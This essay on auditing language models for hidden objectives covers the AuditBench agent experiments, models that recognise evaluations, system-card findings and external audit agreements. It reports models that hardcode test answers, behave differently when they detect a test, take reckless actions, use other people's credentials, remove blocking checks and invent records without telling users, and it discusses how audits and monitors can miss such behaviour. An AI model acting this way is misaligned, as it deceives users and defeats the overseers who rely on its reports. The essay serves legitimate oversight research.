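Other tools distracted the agent. With chat alone, it discovered in 60 of 64 runs that one model withheld information from users who might harm animals. When it also had the ready-made test conversations, it succeeded in only 37. Across the benchmark, the agent questioned the model about a third as often when it read summaries of these conversations as when it had chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from the conversations, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The same conversations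 helped it spot a model that deferred to mistaken users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those.

In other runs the agent had a good clue but couldn't work out the right idea from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. To find the cheating, the agent needed to give the model an impossible problem and read the solution.

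A human expert might have made that connection, and so might a stronger agent than Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable agents may also depend less on helpers to get the most out of a tool. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, reports that tools such as activation oracles give investigating agents no clear gains.

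The success rates are too generous in one way, because a judge who knew the answer picked out the correct guess in the benchmark. An auditor of the town's model would not have the answer and would need to test all ten guesses. If one guess in ten was right in each successful run, only about 6 per cent of all the guesses were right, even with the best tool.

The rates also don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none. All 56 models had something planted in them, and the agent had to submit ten guesses whatever it found. A benefits office checking its own model would need to know this false alarm rate to interpret the agent's report.

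### From planted behaviours to real ones

An audit method that fails to find planted behaviours probably shouldn't be trusted much elsewhere. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted behaviour could be easier or harder to find than an objective that arises by itself.

A planted objective could be easier to find than one that develops gradually, because the extra training that plants it is so narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways that researchers can read. An aim that develops over months of varied training may be spread across more of that activity. The auditors in Marks and colleagues' game also had a short set of documents to find, and the software auditor knew there was a planted behaviour to look for.

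On the other hand, researchers trained these models to withstand questioning. The town's model might not have been trained this way, and might reveal when asked that it gives a lot of weight to caseworkers' comments. Marks and colleagues' model also answered such questions openly before they trained it not to. But a model can only report influences it has some information about, and its written reasons often leave out what influenced it.

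Karvonen and colleagues note that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with the training method, and that nobody knows how well they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. AuditBench supports the first point. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If models with real hidden objectives resemble that type, the 58 per cent figure is of little use to an auditor.

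A fairer test would use a fault that nobody planted. A developer that had found one through its own records could give the model to auditors without telling them what the fault was. There might be few such cases, and the developer's explanation of the fault could be wrong, but the auditors would at least be looking for the kind of fault that audits are meant to find.

The tasks in the two experiments also differed. AuditBench's agent only had to describe a behaviour, and some of the 14, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are habits without any obvious aim. Marks and colleagues' teams had to find the reason behind 52 behaviours, which is much closer to what a court would want to know about a public decision system. The evidence on this task comes from only four teams.

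### Models that recognise a test

Developers often measure a model's behaviour with *evaluations*, which are fixed sets of tasks with criteria for scoring the answers. If the model recognises an evaluation, its answers may not represent what it does in ordinary use, and one might expect it to behave better than usual.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often engage in "metagaming", which here means reasoning about the evaluation itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable evaluations. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the evaluation is for partly explains the difference. For example, a model that assumes the test measures problem-solving might treat a warning as an obstacle in a puzzle. The evaluation was still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in real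 use.

The size and direction of the error therefore both matter, and an auditor can't assume either. If the town's model recognised that a set of applications was invented, it might flag more of them to look vigilant or fewer to look fair. The town could reduce this problem by running real past applications through the model again. Similarly, OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has new models continue them. It warns that when the model has to use other software, inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal the test.

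An auditor also cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicions. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found that the model was aware of being tested at significant rates but did not always say so. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had, which could mean that it is more suspicious or that it is more open about its suspicions.

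### Audits of models in use

These system cards are also the main record of how developers audit their own products. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time of doing something it shouldn't. An ordinary behavioural test could not have shown this awareness, since a model that misunderstood the rules might take the same actions. An *aligned* model behaves as its developers intend, and in July Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. The score allows comparisons with earlier models, but it measures behaviour in the situations the audit covered, and two models with different objectives could get the same score.

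OpenAI uses auditing agents that change a model's task or surroundings, watch what it does and adjust their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Invented records would be alarming in a benefits office. All three behaviours are consistent with a model that puts finishing the task above everything else, but they could also be separate bad habits. OpenAI turns such findings into evaluations that it can repeat on later models.

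When a company audits its own model, the company and its auditing software may share the model's blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic's report on that model as thorough and honest about its limits. But it objects that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model knew it was being tested. The critique considers some of the report's conclusions too confident, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

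Outside bodies have also begun to examine production models. METR's website lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports throughout 2026, an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and two three-week exercises in which specialists looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals more directly with objectives, assessing whether agents working inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to set up a group of agents that ran without human knowledge or permission. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated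 scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company first, and too narrow, because safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this because it offers the service, but the auditing game gives some support to its case, because the only team that failed to find the hidden objective was the one without the training data.

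According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, developers would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining would give stronger evidence than a search, just as switching a feature off gives stronger evidence than seeing it active, but it is expensive for a large model.

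On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training, METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations.

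Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support. These are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model has never attempted it in use inside the company, and that monitors can detect any reasoning about it. A model that hid its intentions during tests might still reveal them in its reasoning, so the fourth claim partly protects against errors in the second. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which weakens that protection.

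Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo's assessors speak to and can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

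The same commentary quotes terms that give Apollo some protection. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the omission affects that conclusion. Readers would know that evidence was missing, which is more than the Houston teachers' expert could say about a particular score, but they still couldn't check the conclusion.

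These agreements are between companies and assessors. OpenAI says they support its commitments under an accord with the White House. But no public authority commissioned them, or any of the other audits described here, to find out what the authority's own decision system was optimising. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general calls a "loss of control". That case may make records public, but a lawsuit about a company's safety practices is very different from an audit of a model that selects people for investigation.

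An authority that buys a language model could ask for some of this access in the contract. AuditBench suggests starting with permission to send the model raw text and to write the opening of its answers, because the most successful tools needed only that and a second model to generate the prompts. The supplier would not have to reveal the model's internals. It would probably resist a request to search the training data, but the auditing game suggests that an auditor should argue hardest for that access.
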